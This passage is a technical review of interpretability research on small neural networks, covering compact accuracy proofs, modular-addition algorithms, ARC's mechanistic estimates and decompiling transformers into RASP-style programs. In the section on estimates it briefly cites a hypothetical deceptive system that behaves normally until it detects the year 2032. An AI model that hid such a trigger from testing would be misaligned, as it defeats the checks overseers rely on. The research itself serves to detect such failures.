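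This proof takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than running the network on every list, and its average bound is 95.3 percent. Gross and colleagues reused it on 604 more networks, trained on longer lists. With numbers up to 63, the average bound was 94.1 percent for lists of five, 91.4 percent for lists of ten and 88.4 percent for lists of twenty, each in under two minutes.

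### Shorter proofs, looser bounds

The number of cases still grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs at each position. That is manageable for 64 numbers, but a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments would have 125 trillion triples. Shorter proofs must avoid checking every triple. One shortcut groups all numbers well below the largest into a single case and assumes the worst entry of the output table for the whole group. Another finds the worst case for each of two tables separately and adds the results.

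Taking the worst case of each table separately can give a very loose bound when both tables depend on the same number, because each worst case may need a different value of it. Suppose f is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, while g is 0 or 1 when y = 1 and 10 or 11 when y = 2. The sum of f and g is never below 10, but their separate minimums add up to 0. Gross and colleagues avoid most of this gap by subtracting the average of g for each y (0.5 and 10.5) from g and adding it to f. The minimum of the new f is 10.5 and the minimum of the new g is −0.5, which gives a bound of 10.

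| Verifier | Operations (approximate) | Average accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every list | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Checks each combination of largest, last and one other number | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Groups small numbers together | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving averages | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Also uses the cheapest approximations of the attention and direct tables | 2^21 | 28.3% |

Gross and colleagues tried the first two strategies in the table and 100 variants of the shorter kind, 102 in all. Shorter proofs gave looser bounds. At this size the shortcuts are not worthwhile, since grouping the small numbers cuts the work by a factor of 16 but loosens the bound by 25 percentage points. Their advantage is that the work grows only with the square of the vocabulary size.

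The experiments also support using these proofs to measure understanding. Describing a network as a black box takes about 2^30 numbers, 64 scores for each of the 2^24 lists. The second proof in the table leaves about 2^14 numbers unexplained, and the shorter ones leave about 2^12 or 2^13. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention table was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity. Gross told AXRP that the project started as an attempt to get proofs and became a way of measuring explanations, because proofs about networks are so hard to get.

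### Noise that a proof can't ignore

The attention table is the product of four weight matrices, two of which are the same embedding matrix. Each matrix is mostly one strong pattern, plus small leftovers with no visible structure. Approximating the four matrices separately would take less computation than multiplying them out, and the approximation is accurate. But when Gross and colleagues bounded the leftovers in the worst case, the result was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

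Suppose the leftovers in four matrices are independent random entries of +ε or −ε, and each multiplication sums over 32 dimensions, as in these networks. Each entry of the product is then a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms of size ε⁴. The signs mostly cancel, so the total is typically about as large as √32,768 ≈ 181 terms. A proof that doesn't track the signs has to allow for all 32,768 terms having the same sign, which makes its bound about 181 times too large after only three multiplications. A deeper network has many more multiplications.

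Multiplying out the matrices would show whether the noise cancels, but the proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the noise cancels. In the interview, Gross gave the example of random vectors in a high-dimensional space, which are almost always nearly perpendicular. Proving this for a particular set of vectors requires comparing every pair, unless someone chose them by a systematic rule. He therefore suggested changing the networks, first by training them further to suppress noise that has no function, and then by replacing arrangements that work on average with ones that work by design.

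### Two ways to add on a clock face

The max networks have no MLP, so Gross and colleagues' first proofs did not have to handle the ReLUs that make verification hard. Later work studied networks that learn addition modulo a prime p, such as 59. In modular addition, sums wrap around as they do on a twelve-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one transformer does this. It places each number a on a circle at the angle ka, where k is a whole multiple of 2π/p, and represents it by the coordinates cos(ka) and sin(ka), known as Fourier features. Multiplying the coordinates of a and b gives the angle of their sum, by the identity

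cos(k(a + b)) = cos(ka)cos(kb) − sin(ka)sin(kb)

and a similar one for the sine. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(k(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 2π/59, the neighbouring answers still score 0.994, so the network adds up the scores for a handful of different values of k. The correct answer is the only one that scores 1 on all of them.

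Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas called this the Clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), they showed that very similar networks often learn a different one, the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. To add 8 and 6 on a twelve-hour clock, the network averages the points at 240 and 180 degrees, which gives a point at 210 degrees, just inside the circle. The MLP doubles that angle to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the position of 2.

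The Pizza algorithm has a weak spot. The average of two nearly opposite points lies close to the centre, where its angle is hard to read. The score is

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

and the first factor shrinks to almost nothing for such pairs. Other values of k can make up for this, because points that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others.

A transformer with constant attention weights every position equally, so its attention layer can only average, and it tends to learn the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width and found sharp switches between Pizza and the other algorithm, Clock. Many networks also ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel, and some did something more complicated.

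The difference between Clock and Pizza matters for a compact proof, which depends on the mechanism, but not for a specification proof. A verifier built for Clock may prove nothing about a Pizza network that is just as accurate.

The difference between the algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders under several divisions. For example, a neuron with frequency 15 in a Pizza network modulo 59 responds to numbers spaced about 59/15, or nearly 4, apart. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of numbers spaced in this way, and the groups together single out one number. Once the inputs are relabelled, the Pizza neurons look the same as those of simpler networks.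 That would help someone write one program for both kinds of network, but a proof about the weights still has to account for the low-level differences.

### An MLP that approximates an integral

Earlier studies had confirmed that the MLP in a Pizza network doubles angles, but only by running it on every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the MLP does this. The paper's networks have 512 neurons and constant attention, and add modulo 59.

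Each neuron has an angle φ of its own. It responds according to how closely the angle of the averaged input matches φ, and it raises the scores of answers at an angle of about 2φ. The angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. If there were infinitely many neurons, their contributions would add up to the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. The right side is the score that the network needs. With finitely many neurons, each contributes a rectangle whose height is the value of the curve at its φ, as in the school method for estimating the area under a curve.

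This makes it possible to bound the error without running the network on any input. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into a linear half, which is easy to handle exactly, and an absolute-value half. For the absolute-value half, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so within each rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from φ. Adding up these differences takes one pass over the neurons, and the total bounds the error for every a, b and c.

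For the four frequencies of the main network, the error bounds were between 48 and 70 percent of the integral's average size. The true errors, found by running every input, were between 3 and 5 percent. The bounds ignore that rectangles packed too tightly in one place partly make up for gaps next to them, and Yip and colleagues knew no efficient way to account for this. Any bound below 100 percent still shows that the explanation captures something. But the bounds cover only one step of the computation, so they don't prove that the network adds correctly, although it does on all 3,481 pairs.

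Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron's main frequency was the same for reading and writing, as the explanation requires. In those 100, the integral fitted closely in 295 of 358 combinations of network and frequency, with a median bound of 40 percent, compared with 85 percent for a bound that ignores the mechanism.

They also explained why the network's outputs fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, even though the MLP averages and doubles. Anyone identifying the algorithm from the outputs alone would have chosen the wrong one. The better fit to Clock arises because most neurons carry a weaker second signal at twice their main frequency. This signal adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)), which favours the right answer exactly when a and b lie opposite each other and the Pizza signal fades.

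### Telling a better explanation from a worse one

Modular addition is a group operation, a way of combining two things that can always be undone. Another is doing one reordering of five objects after another, which gives one of the 120 possible reorderings. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to take two reorderings and output the combined one.

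Two groups had already explained such networks in different ways. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, but they did not explain how ReLUs would multiply them. Stander and colleagues observed that each neuron treats certain families of reorderings alike, such as all those that move a particular object to a particular place. Wu and colleagues found structure that explains both observations. It can be described using five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions, one for each object. Reordering the objects moves the arrows onto one another. In the simplest case, the network has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of arrows, and together these neurons give every answer a score that depends only on how it differs from the correct one.

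This symmetry makes a short proof possible. The verifier receives the weights and a label for each neuron identifying the arrows it represents. It builds an idealised network that follows the labels exactly. In this network, the right answer leads the others by the same margin for every input, so a single run is enough to find the margin. The verifier then computes an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin exceeds this limit, the real network must be right. Wrong labels can weaken the bound but can't make it false, because the verifier measures how far the real weights are from those the labels imply.

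Wu and colleagues built another verifier from Stander and colleagues' explanation and compared the two with running all 14,400 pairs:

| Basis of the verifier | Average accuracy bound |
|---|---|
| Every input | 100% |
| Families of reorderings (Stander and colleagues) | 0% |
| Arrows (Wu and colleagues) | 50.4% |

The arrows verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for the exhaustive run. Its average bound is misleading, because the bound was close to 100 percent for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. The bound was at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks.

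When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many didn't follow the explanation. In some, a direction that should be the same for all neurons in a circuit varied, and in others some pairs of arrows had no neuron. The average bound for the 55 networks without either defect was 91.7 percent. All 100 networks have the properties that the two earlier groups described, so those properties alone could not have distinguished the networks with these defects from the rest.

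A bound of zero does not show that the earlier explanation is false. Turning an informal explanation into a verifier takes many choices, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. They consider a tight bound strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound only weak evidence against one. They found the opposite for a common experimental test, in which researchers alter parts of a network and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. When they applied this test to a network that the families explanation could not fit, the results still supported the explanation.

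### What each kind of proof is good for

An accuracy bound applies directly to the network that people run, apart from rounding, so it needs no second theorem to connect it to that network. Because the verifier works case by case, it can report which inputs it has certified as well as the overall percentage. A developer could use the network on those inputs and handle the rest another way.

But the proofs fail to certify many lists that the networks get right. In the max task, the average network fails on about 13,000 lists, while the best compact proof leaves about 790,000 uncertified. Gross and colleagues' method can in principle bound any score with a formal definition, including a safety property, but every proof they report bounds accuracy on a task with known answers. People who had studied the network closely also had to write a new argument for each new task.

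People can prove an extracted program correct on every input, for lists of any length, and can read it, change it and run it in place of the network. For the max task, one line of Python is enough, and nobody had to extract it from the network. Together with the accuracy bound, this gives a partial equivalence proof that the program and the average network agree on at least 95.3 percent of lists.

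### Attempts at deeper networks

All of these networks have a single layer of attention or ReLUs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a project that Gross helped lead, tries to write such proofs automatically for language models with several layers. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the activations of all layers from one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof supposes that the features are a complete explanation and then bounds the error of that claim one layer after another:

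εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + τₗ

Here εₗ is the error after layer l, Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, and τₗ is the error added by predicting the next layer's features from the current layer's. If every layer could stretch differences by a factor of up to 3, ten layers could multiply an initial error by up to 59,049.

The new error is a problem too. The proof saves work only if it can pass each feature through a layer separately, since the number of feature combinations grows exponentially. ReLUs allow this only approximately. If one feature contributes 2 to a neuron and another contributes −1, the neuron outputs 1, but the two features taken separately give 2 + 0 = 2. With current crosscoders, the bound is vacuous (it proves nothing) for a whole language model, though not within a single MLP layer.

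The error term may be more useful as a training signal. On a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for 30 percent of the total feature strength on average. Penalising interactions while training the crosscoder raised this to 60 percent with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. With a suitable penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63 percent of the performance recovered with all features, compared with 10 percent without the penalty.

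Other work points to the same difficulty with depth. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025) proves that a fixed piece of text can make a one-layer transformer's output insensitive to the rest of its input, but reports that the same method gives bounds too loose to be useful for deeper models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) carries certificates across layers by approximating the whole stack with a linear function around one input. This avoids much of the growth in the bound, but the certificates hold only for inputs near that one, whereas compact proofs cover the whole task.

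### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has pursued this idea. In ARC's terms, a mechanistic estimate is a figure for a network's accuracy derived from the weights alone, without running the network on sample inputs. Unlike a proof, it may assume that noise cancels unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In the example of the four noisy matrices, an estimate would use 181, while a proof has to use 32,768.

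This works well when the noise really is random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) tracks how each layer transforms the statistics of its inputs, such as their averages and spread. For wide MLPs with random weights, this was more accurate than running sample inputs with the same amount of computation. The paper conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can match any other method if it can use the history of how training selected the weights. The conjecture, which the authors call bold, would imply that it is possible to estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

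Estimates are most useful in practice for rare failures, because sampling already measures ordinary accuracy with little compute. A 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs requires about three billion samples. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), Jacob Hilton of ARC gave the example of a deceptive system that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure might never appear in testing but become common later. However, an estimate gives a deployed system no proven guarantee, and its assumptions could fail for the very weights that cause the rare behaviour.

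In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases. *AlgZoo* counts a network as fully explained only if the explanation's total "surprise", measured in bits, is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training needed to find the weights. Every check whose result could have turned out otherwise adds to the surprise, as does any difference between the explanation's estimate of the network's accuracy and the true accuracy. A less demanding standard is that the estimate should be as accurate as one obtained by sampling with the same amount of computation.

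Most of ARC's effort has gone into recurrent ReLU networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | List length | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less fully understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | not understood |

The 10-parameter network divides the input plane into six regions and is linear in each. It is always right in four of them. In the other two, it compares the inputs using weights that differ by about 1 part in 2^11, which shifts its decision boundary slightly and causes the errors. The explanation takes about 40 bits to state, 22 of them to specify that two pairs of weights are so nearly equal. It also shows how to build a perfect network by hand. With every weight set to 1 or −1, the hidden state after two inputs is ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁),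 and the output layer only has to compare them.

Checking the regions one by one quickly becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. That network is about as large as Michaud and colleagues' adder, but ARC also wants to account for the network's mistakes.

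The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC can describe five of them. One holds the largest number seen up to the previous step, or zero if all were negative. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Others compute the maximum with one of the numbers left out, which is useful because the overall maximum drops only when the number left out is the largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99 percent accuracy, better than the trained one. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC found no counterparts in the handmade network for most of the trained neurons. ARC had an algorithm that worked for the task but didn't know how closely the trained network follows it.

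ARC has posed an open challenge to use this network's weights to estimate its accuracy as well as sampling does. ARC would regard success on most of the collection's larger networks as a major breakthrough, even though language models can easily do the tasks.

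## Programs extracted from small transformers, 2021 to 2026

A recurrent network carries a hidden state from step to step, so researchers looked for a program in the form of a table of states or, with MIPS, a loop that updates a few variables. A transformer has no such state. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, published RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's layers. The main extraction methods for transformers build on RASP.

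### A language shaped like attention

A RASP variable holds one value for each position of the input. The variable `tokens` holds the input symbols, and `positions` holds their places in the sequence. The operation `select` compares every position, as a query, with every position, as a key, and records which pairs meet a condition. The operation `aggregate` gives each query the average of some variable over the keys selected for it. All other operations work on each position separately. In a transformer, attention performs `select` and `aggregate`, and MLP layers perform the other operations.

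This program marks every letter that repeats the letter before it:

```
previous = select(keys=positions, queries=positions, key == query - 1)
before   = aggregate(previous, tokens)
repeated = (tokens == before)
```

On the word "hello", `before` holds a blank, then h, e, l and l. It equals `tokens` only at the fourth position, so the program marks the second l.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Extracting a program from an ordinary transformer is harder, because training does not encourage the network to keep each variable in its own part of the residual stream, as Tracr does. Several groups have recovered programs from Tracr-compiled networks, but those networks contained a clean RASP program from the start.

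### Networks built to convert into code

One solution is to restrict the network so that training can only produce a program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, did this with a few constraints on the weights. Each layer writes its output to a new slot of the residual stream instead of adding it to the existing contents. Each slot holds one variable, which takes one of k values. An attention head reads three variables, one each for queries, keys and values. For each query value, a table specifies the single key value that the head looks for. The head copies from the nearest position with that key value, or from a marker at the start of the sequence if there is none. Feed-forward layers are lookup tables, and a special kind of head can count.

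One of their networks reads letters and digits in alternation. When a letter repeats, the network has to output the digit that followed it earlier, so after "a 2 b 0 a" the answer is 2. The first head copies to each position the symbol just before it, which puts an "a" at the position of the 2. From the last "a", the second head looks for a position where the first head stored an "a" and copies the digit from that position. The Python code for the first head is a list of cases: position 2 looks at position 1, position 3 looks at position 2, and so on. But position 9 looks at position 0, where a programmer would have written 8.

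Gradient descent can't directly adjust a choice between discrete options, and there are too many combinations to try one by one. A head that chooses among two variables with ten values each has 2³ × 10¹⁰ possible settings, or 80 billion. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a probability for each option. Each choice starts as a mix of the options and moves closer to a single option during training. When training ends, the method keeps the most probable option for each choice.

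The program and this final network are equal by construction, whereas proving equivalence was the hard part for recurrent networks. Every setting of the discrete weights corresponds to one Python program, and Friedman and colleagues call the two functionally identical. The argument concerns the conversion procedure, so it covers every input without sampling, although nobody has verified it with a proof checker. Rounding causes little trouble because the variables are categories or bounded whole numbers, which computers store exactly.

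Friedman and colleagues report accuracy on par with standard transformers of comparable size on tasks that include sorting, matching brackets, finding names in text and classifying sentences. But they also report that the constraints make training harder, because discrete choices are difficult to optimise, and their method has trouble with longer inputs. Exact code can also be hard to read. In the language tasks, each word is represented by a handful of learned categories, and a person has to infer what each category means from the words in it.

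Lai-Dang, Kang and Son's Adaptive Transformer Programs (2025) aim to narrow the gap between performance and interpretability. According to Zhang and colleagues, these models also convert deterministically into programs that operate on categories or finite grids of values.

Zhang and colleagues' Discrete Transformer doesn't require the extracted program to match the network exactly. The method labels an attention head as reading from a fixed distance back if most of its attention goes there at a large fraction of positions, so the label can be wrong at the others. The formulas for the MLPs only have to fit recorded inputs and outputs. The method also drops variables with small output weights and heads that fit no known pattern, which Zhang and colleagues found to be noise or duplicates. They claim only that the code approximates the network with high fidelity on the relevant inputs. They also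 found that their networks gave the right outputs before all the choices had become discrete, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a network is ready to be converted to code.

### Translating an ordinary transformer

All these methods require a special network. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), instead starts from small transformers that use the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and are trained in the usual way.

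Their target language, D-RASP, replaces RASP's yes-or-no conditions with numbers, so that it can express whatever attention computes. It begins with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position these hold a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the symbol or the place in the sequence. There are four operations:

- `select` takes a query variable, a key variable and a matrix A, and gives each pair of positions the score qᵀAk. A simpler form scores the keys alone.
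- `aggregate` adds up the scores from one or more selects, applies softmax, and averages a variable with the resulting shares.
- `element_wise_op` applies some function at each position separately.
- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to give every possible next symbol a score.

The prediction comes from the sum of these scores. If A is the identity matrix and both variables are `token`, `select` scores 1 where the symbols match and 0 elsewhere, like the condition `key == query` in RASP.

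The translation multiplies out what the network computes. Before the first layer, the residual stream is E·token + P·pos, where E and P are the matrices that turn symbols and positions into vectors. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying their two streams through QᵀK, and the product has four terms:

tokenᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)token + tokenᵀ(EᵀQᵀKP)pos + posᵀ(PᵀQᵀKE)token + posᵀ(PᵀQᵀKP)pos

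Each bracket is a fixed matrix calculated from the weights, so each term becomes one `select`. The matrix in the first bracket has a row and a column for every symbol and shows how strongly each symbol attends to every other, like the attention table that Gross and colleagues used in their proofs. The head's output is also a sum of variables times fixed matrices, where the variables are the averaged `token` and the averaged `pos`. After the first layer, the stream therefore has the same form with more variables, and the same step works for the next layer. Huang and colleagues prove by induction that the finished program computes the same function as the network.

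Two things limit what this theorem achieves. It doesn't open the MLPs: each one becomes an `element_wise_op` whose function is the original MLP, weights and all. And it assumes that layer normalisation is linear. A GPT-2 layer doesn't read the residual stream x directly, but first subtracts the average of x's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ(x). Because σ(x) depends on all the terms in the sum together, dividing by it stops them from separating. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant γ′ can take over:

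(x − x̄) / √(σ²(x) + ε) · γ + β  becomes  (x − x̄) · γ′ + β

The theorem requires the two sides to be exactly equal. A trained network will hardly ever meet this condition, because its standard deviations vary from input to input. Huang and colleagues cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models to run with linear normalisation and lost little performance. But fine-tuning produces a different network, so the theorem would be relevant only to a developer who deploys the fine-tuned one.

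### From sixteen million lines to three

The exact program is far too long to read. Each head creates a new averaged copy of every existing variable and needs one `select` for every pair of variables. With four heads per layer, the two initial variables become 11 after one layer, then 56, 281 and 1,406. The fourth layer alone needs 315,844 selects (4 × 281²).

Huang and colleagues report lengths for two networks that find the most frequent letter in a string, both with four heads per layer. The translation has 56 lines for the one-layer network and 16,201,616 for the four-layer network. These counts include a step that splits each MLP into separate functions of single variables, which is not exact. By the counting formula that Huang and colleagues print, the translations that the theorem covers have 38 and 331,700 lines. In both cases pruning left the same three lines:

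```
counts     = aggregate(token)            # equal attention to all positions
scores     = project(counts, identity)   # ignoring the special markers
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

Pruning puts a trainable gate on each connection. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant, so the connection no longer carries information about the input. Training balances closing as many gates as possible against keeping the output probabilities close to the original network's. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first prunes connections between whole heads and MLPs. It then unfolds only the remaining connections into separate paths, prunes those paths, and finally prunes the individual selects.

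When the method replaces an MLP with single-variable functions, each function is itself a small MLP, refitted so that the sum of the functions reproduces the original MLP's effect. Separate functions are easier to interpret, and 88 percent of the MLP operations in the published programs have a single input.

The last stage tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with entries from a library. The MLP entries include doing nothing and "hardening", which sets the largest number in a list to 1 and the rest to 0. The matrix entries include the identity, a shift by one place, and a preference for later positions. The method accepts a replacement if the program still agrees with the network closely enough. In the published programs, library entries replaced 34 percent of the selects, 30 percent of the projections and 19 percent of the MLP operations. For the matrices that are left, the method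 pushes values towards zero and whole numbers. For the MLPs that are left, a person looks at sample inputs and outputs and guesses the rule.

Huang and colleagues measure match accuracy throughout on random inputs of up to 150 symbols. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that training scored. They vary the pressure to prune, declare success if at least one program reaches 90 percent match accuracy, and keep the shortest program that does.

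A short proof shows that the three-line program meets its specification. Averaging `token` over all positions gives each letter's share of the string. The identity matrix passes those shares on as scores, and softmax preserves their order. The highest-scoring letter is therefore the most frequent one, for strings of any length without ties. The proof does not cover the four-layer network. The evidence that the network computes the same function is that it matched the program on about 100 percent of sampled strings. There are about 10²¹² strings of 150 letters, too many to test them all.

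### A bracket checker on a short string

Another program checks nested brackets, with "a" for an opening bracket, "b" for a closing one, and at most four levels of nesting. At every position the network has to say which symbols may come next, including a marker for the end of the string. The decompiled program has four lines:

```
a1         = aggregate(token)            # equal attention to all positions
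new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
scores     = project(new_a1, identity)
prediction = sigmoid(scores)
```

The sigmoid function turns each score into a separate yes or no, so several symbols can be allowed together. The first line calculates which share of the positions so far holds an "a", a "b" or the start marker. The library has no entry for the function in the second line, so Huang and colleagues inspected its behaviour on sample inputs and read off three rules:

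- "a" may come next if #a − #b < 4 × #start.
- "b" may come next if #a > #b.
- The string may end if #a = #b.

Attention produces shares and not counts, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share can serve as the unit of measurement. On the string "abaaaa" the program goes through these steps:

| Read so far | Share of a | Share of b | Share of start | Depth | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
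| nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | a, end |
| a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | a, b |
| ab | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | a, end |
| aba | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | a, b |
| abaa | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2 | a, b |
| abaaa | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3 | a, b |
| abaaaa | 5/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 4 | b |

In the last row, the share of "a" exceeds the share of "b" by 4/7, which is four times the share of the start marker, so another "a" would exceed the depth limit.

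The three rules are correct at every length because #a − #b is the nesting depth, but the network may fail on long strings. After n letters, a change of one level moves the difference in shares by only 1/(n + 1). If the trained MLP's boundary is off by 0.001 from the midpoint between depths 3 and 4, that error can cause mistakes once half a level is worth no more than 0.001, at about 500 letters. The real network got every tested string right up to length 100 and 98.3 percent right at lengths 101 to 150. Shrinking margins would produce this pattern, although Huang and colleagues don't trace the errors. A proof that the three rules are correct at every length would therefore not hold for the network, which already fails on some strings of 101 to 150 letters.

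### Where the proof ends

For an ordinary trained transformer, the sampled evidence begins before the theorem can even apply:

| Step | What changes | Evidence that the outputs stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Linearise layer normalisation | a constant replaces the division by σ(x) | match on sampled inputs |
| Translate into D-RASP | the weights become a program | theorem |
| Prune | constants replace most signals | match on sampled inputs |
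| Split MLPs | refitted functions replace the originals | match on sampled inputs |
| Substitute library entries | simple operations replace fitted ones | match on sampled inputs |
| State the remaining MLPs as rules | words replace a function | inspection of examples |

Match accuracy averages 93 percent after linearisation and the first round of pruning, and 95 percent at the end. The 90 percent threshold is low compared with the agreement Weiss and colleagues reported, since many of their extracted automata agreed with the original networks on more than 99 percent of strings. Some programs fall below 90 percent in their final, readable form. Library entries reduced the match from 92 to 80 percent for a task that interleaves three majority votes, and from 94 to 86 percent for one of the counting networks. Both tasks have a second network whose program stays above 90 percent.

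A program with a 90 percent match is useful for seeing roughly what a network does, but a proof that the program meets a specification doesn't apply to the network. Huang and colleagues don't try to bound the effect of the parts they remove. Bounding it in the worst case, as Gross and colleagues did for their one-layer networks, would turn a match into a partial equivalence proof, but the loose bounds on deeper networks would be a problem here too.

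### What a failed extraction shows

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths up to 150. They count a network as length-generalising if it is at least 90 percent accurate at lengths 101 to 150. For each task they kept the network that length-generalised best, plus some others for comparison.

| Group | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, length-generalising | 8 | 8 |
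| Algorithmic tasks, others | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, length-generalising | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, others | 3 | 0 |

The researchers had expected this pattern because of an earlier conjecture that a transformer generalises to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task, since a short program works the same way at every length. On this view, a network that fails on long strings contains no short program, so failing to extract one is an "interesting scientific insight" about the network rather than a fault of the method.

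The results on algorithmic tasks support this. The table of networks trained on these tasks includes several designs and training stages for the same task, and decompilation worked for every network that length-generalised and for no other. The number of layers mattered much less. Decompilation could work for one two-layer network and fail for another, and it could work for both a two-layer and a four-layer network if they generalised.

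Two of the three failures, however, provide little evidence about decompilation, because the networks had not learned their tasks. The network for binary addition, the task on which MIPS extracted its verified adder, was right on only 50 percent of inputs even at the lengths it was trained on. The parity network reached 93.9 percent. A program faithful to either network would have to reproduce its mistakes.

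The requirement to match mistakes also affects networks that are accurate on short inputs. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were at least 99.4 percent accurate up to length 50 and then broke down, and required a match only up to length 50. They could then decompile three of the six. Those three had a short program for lengths up to 50, and decompilation had originally failed because they behaved erratically on longer strings. The other three still matched almost nothing once layer normalisation was made linear. These three are the best evidence for Huang and colleagues' view, since they solve the task without any short program that the method can find.

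The formal languages provide evidence against it. Five of the 14 length-generalising networks could not be decompiled, and one of them checks brackets with up to three levels of nesting. It made no errors at any tested length. A short program for the task certainly exists, since one can take the program for depth 4 and change the 4 to a 3, and the method succeeded at depths 2, 4 and 12. Either this network solves the task in some other way or the method missed its program, and the failure alone doesn't settle which. (For another of the five, a language over the symbols 0, 1 and 2, theoretical work had predicted that a close relative of D-RASP can't express it.)

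Huang and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights and found that length generalisation and decompilability did not always coincide. All ten networks trained to copy strings without repeated pairs length-generalised, but only seven could be decompiled. None of the ten trained on interleaved majority votes length-generalised, but two could still be decompiled.

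All the failures among networks that generalise occurred when a constant replaced the division in layer normalisation. Those networks therefore depend on the division, but a language with division as an operation might still describe them briefly. Huang and colleagues partly tested this by pruning the failed networks with their original normalisation in place. Most still needed a large share of their connections, which suggests that the division isn't the only obstacle. They also acknowledge that the method can miss a short program if normalisation isn't close to linear or the MLPs can't be split. A failure therefore rules out only the short programs that this search could have reached, whereas a program that matches a network on 95 percent of inputs describes most of its behaviour.

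### The right answer by the right steps

Match accuracy compares only outputs, and different algorithms can produce the same outputs, as the Clock and Pizza networks do for modular addition. This matters when the program is meant to explain a network that stays in use, because two procedures that agree on every sampled input can differ on others. If the program also follows the network's intermediate steps, there is better reason to expect agreement outside the sample, though still no proof.

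Palumbo and colleagues turned this into a set of axioms. They divide the network into a sequence of components, such as its layers, and the program into equally many steps. One set of functions, α, translates the network's activations after each component into the program's variables. Another set, γ, translates the variables back into activations. There are four requirements, and each has to hold on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

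1. Prefix equivalence: run both from the beginning up to any step, and α of the network's activations equals the program's variables.
2. Component equivalence: give any single step of the program the variables that α reads from the network just before it, and the result equals what α reads just after.
3. Prefix replaceability: run the program up to any step, translate its variables into activations with γ, let the network finish, and the answer is the network's own.
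4. Component replaceability: replace any single component of the network with the program's step, and the answer stays the same.

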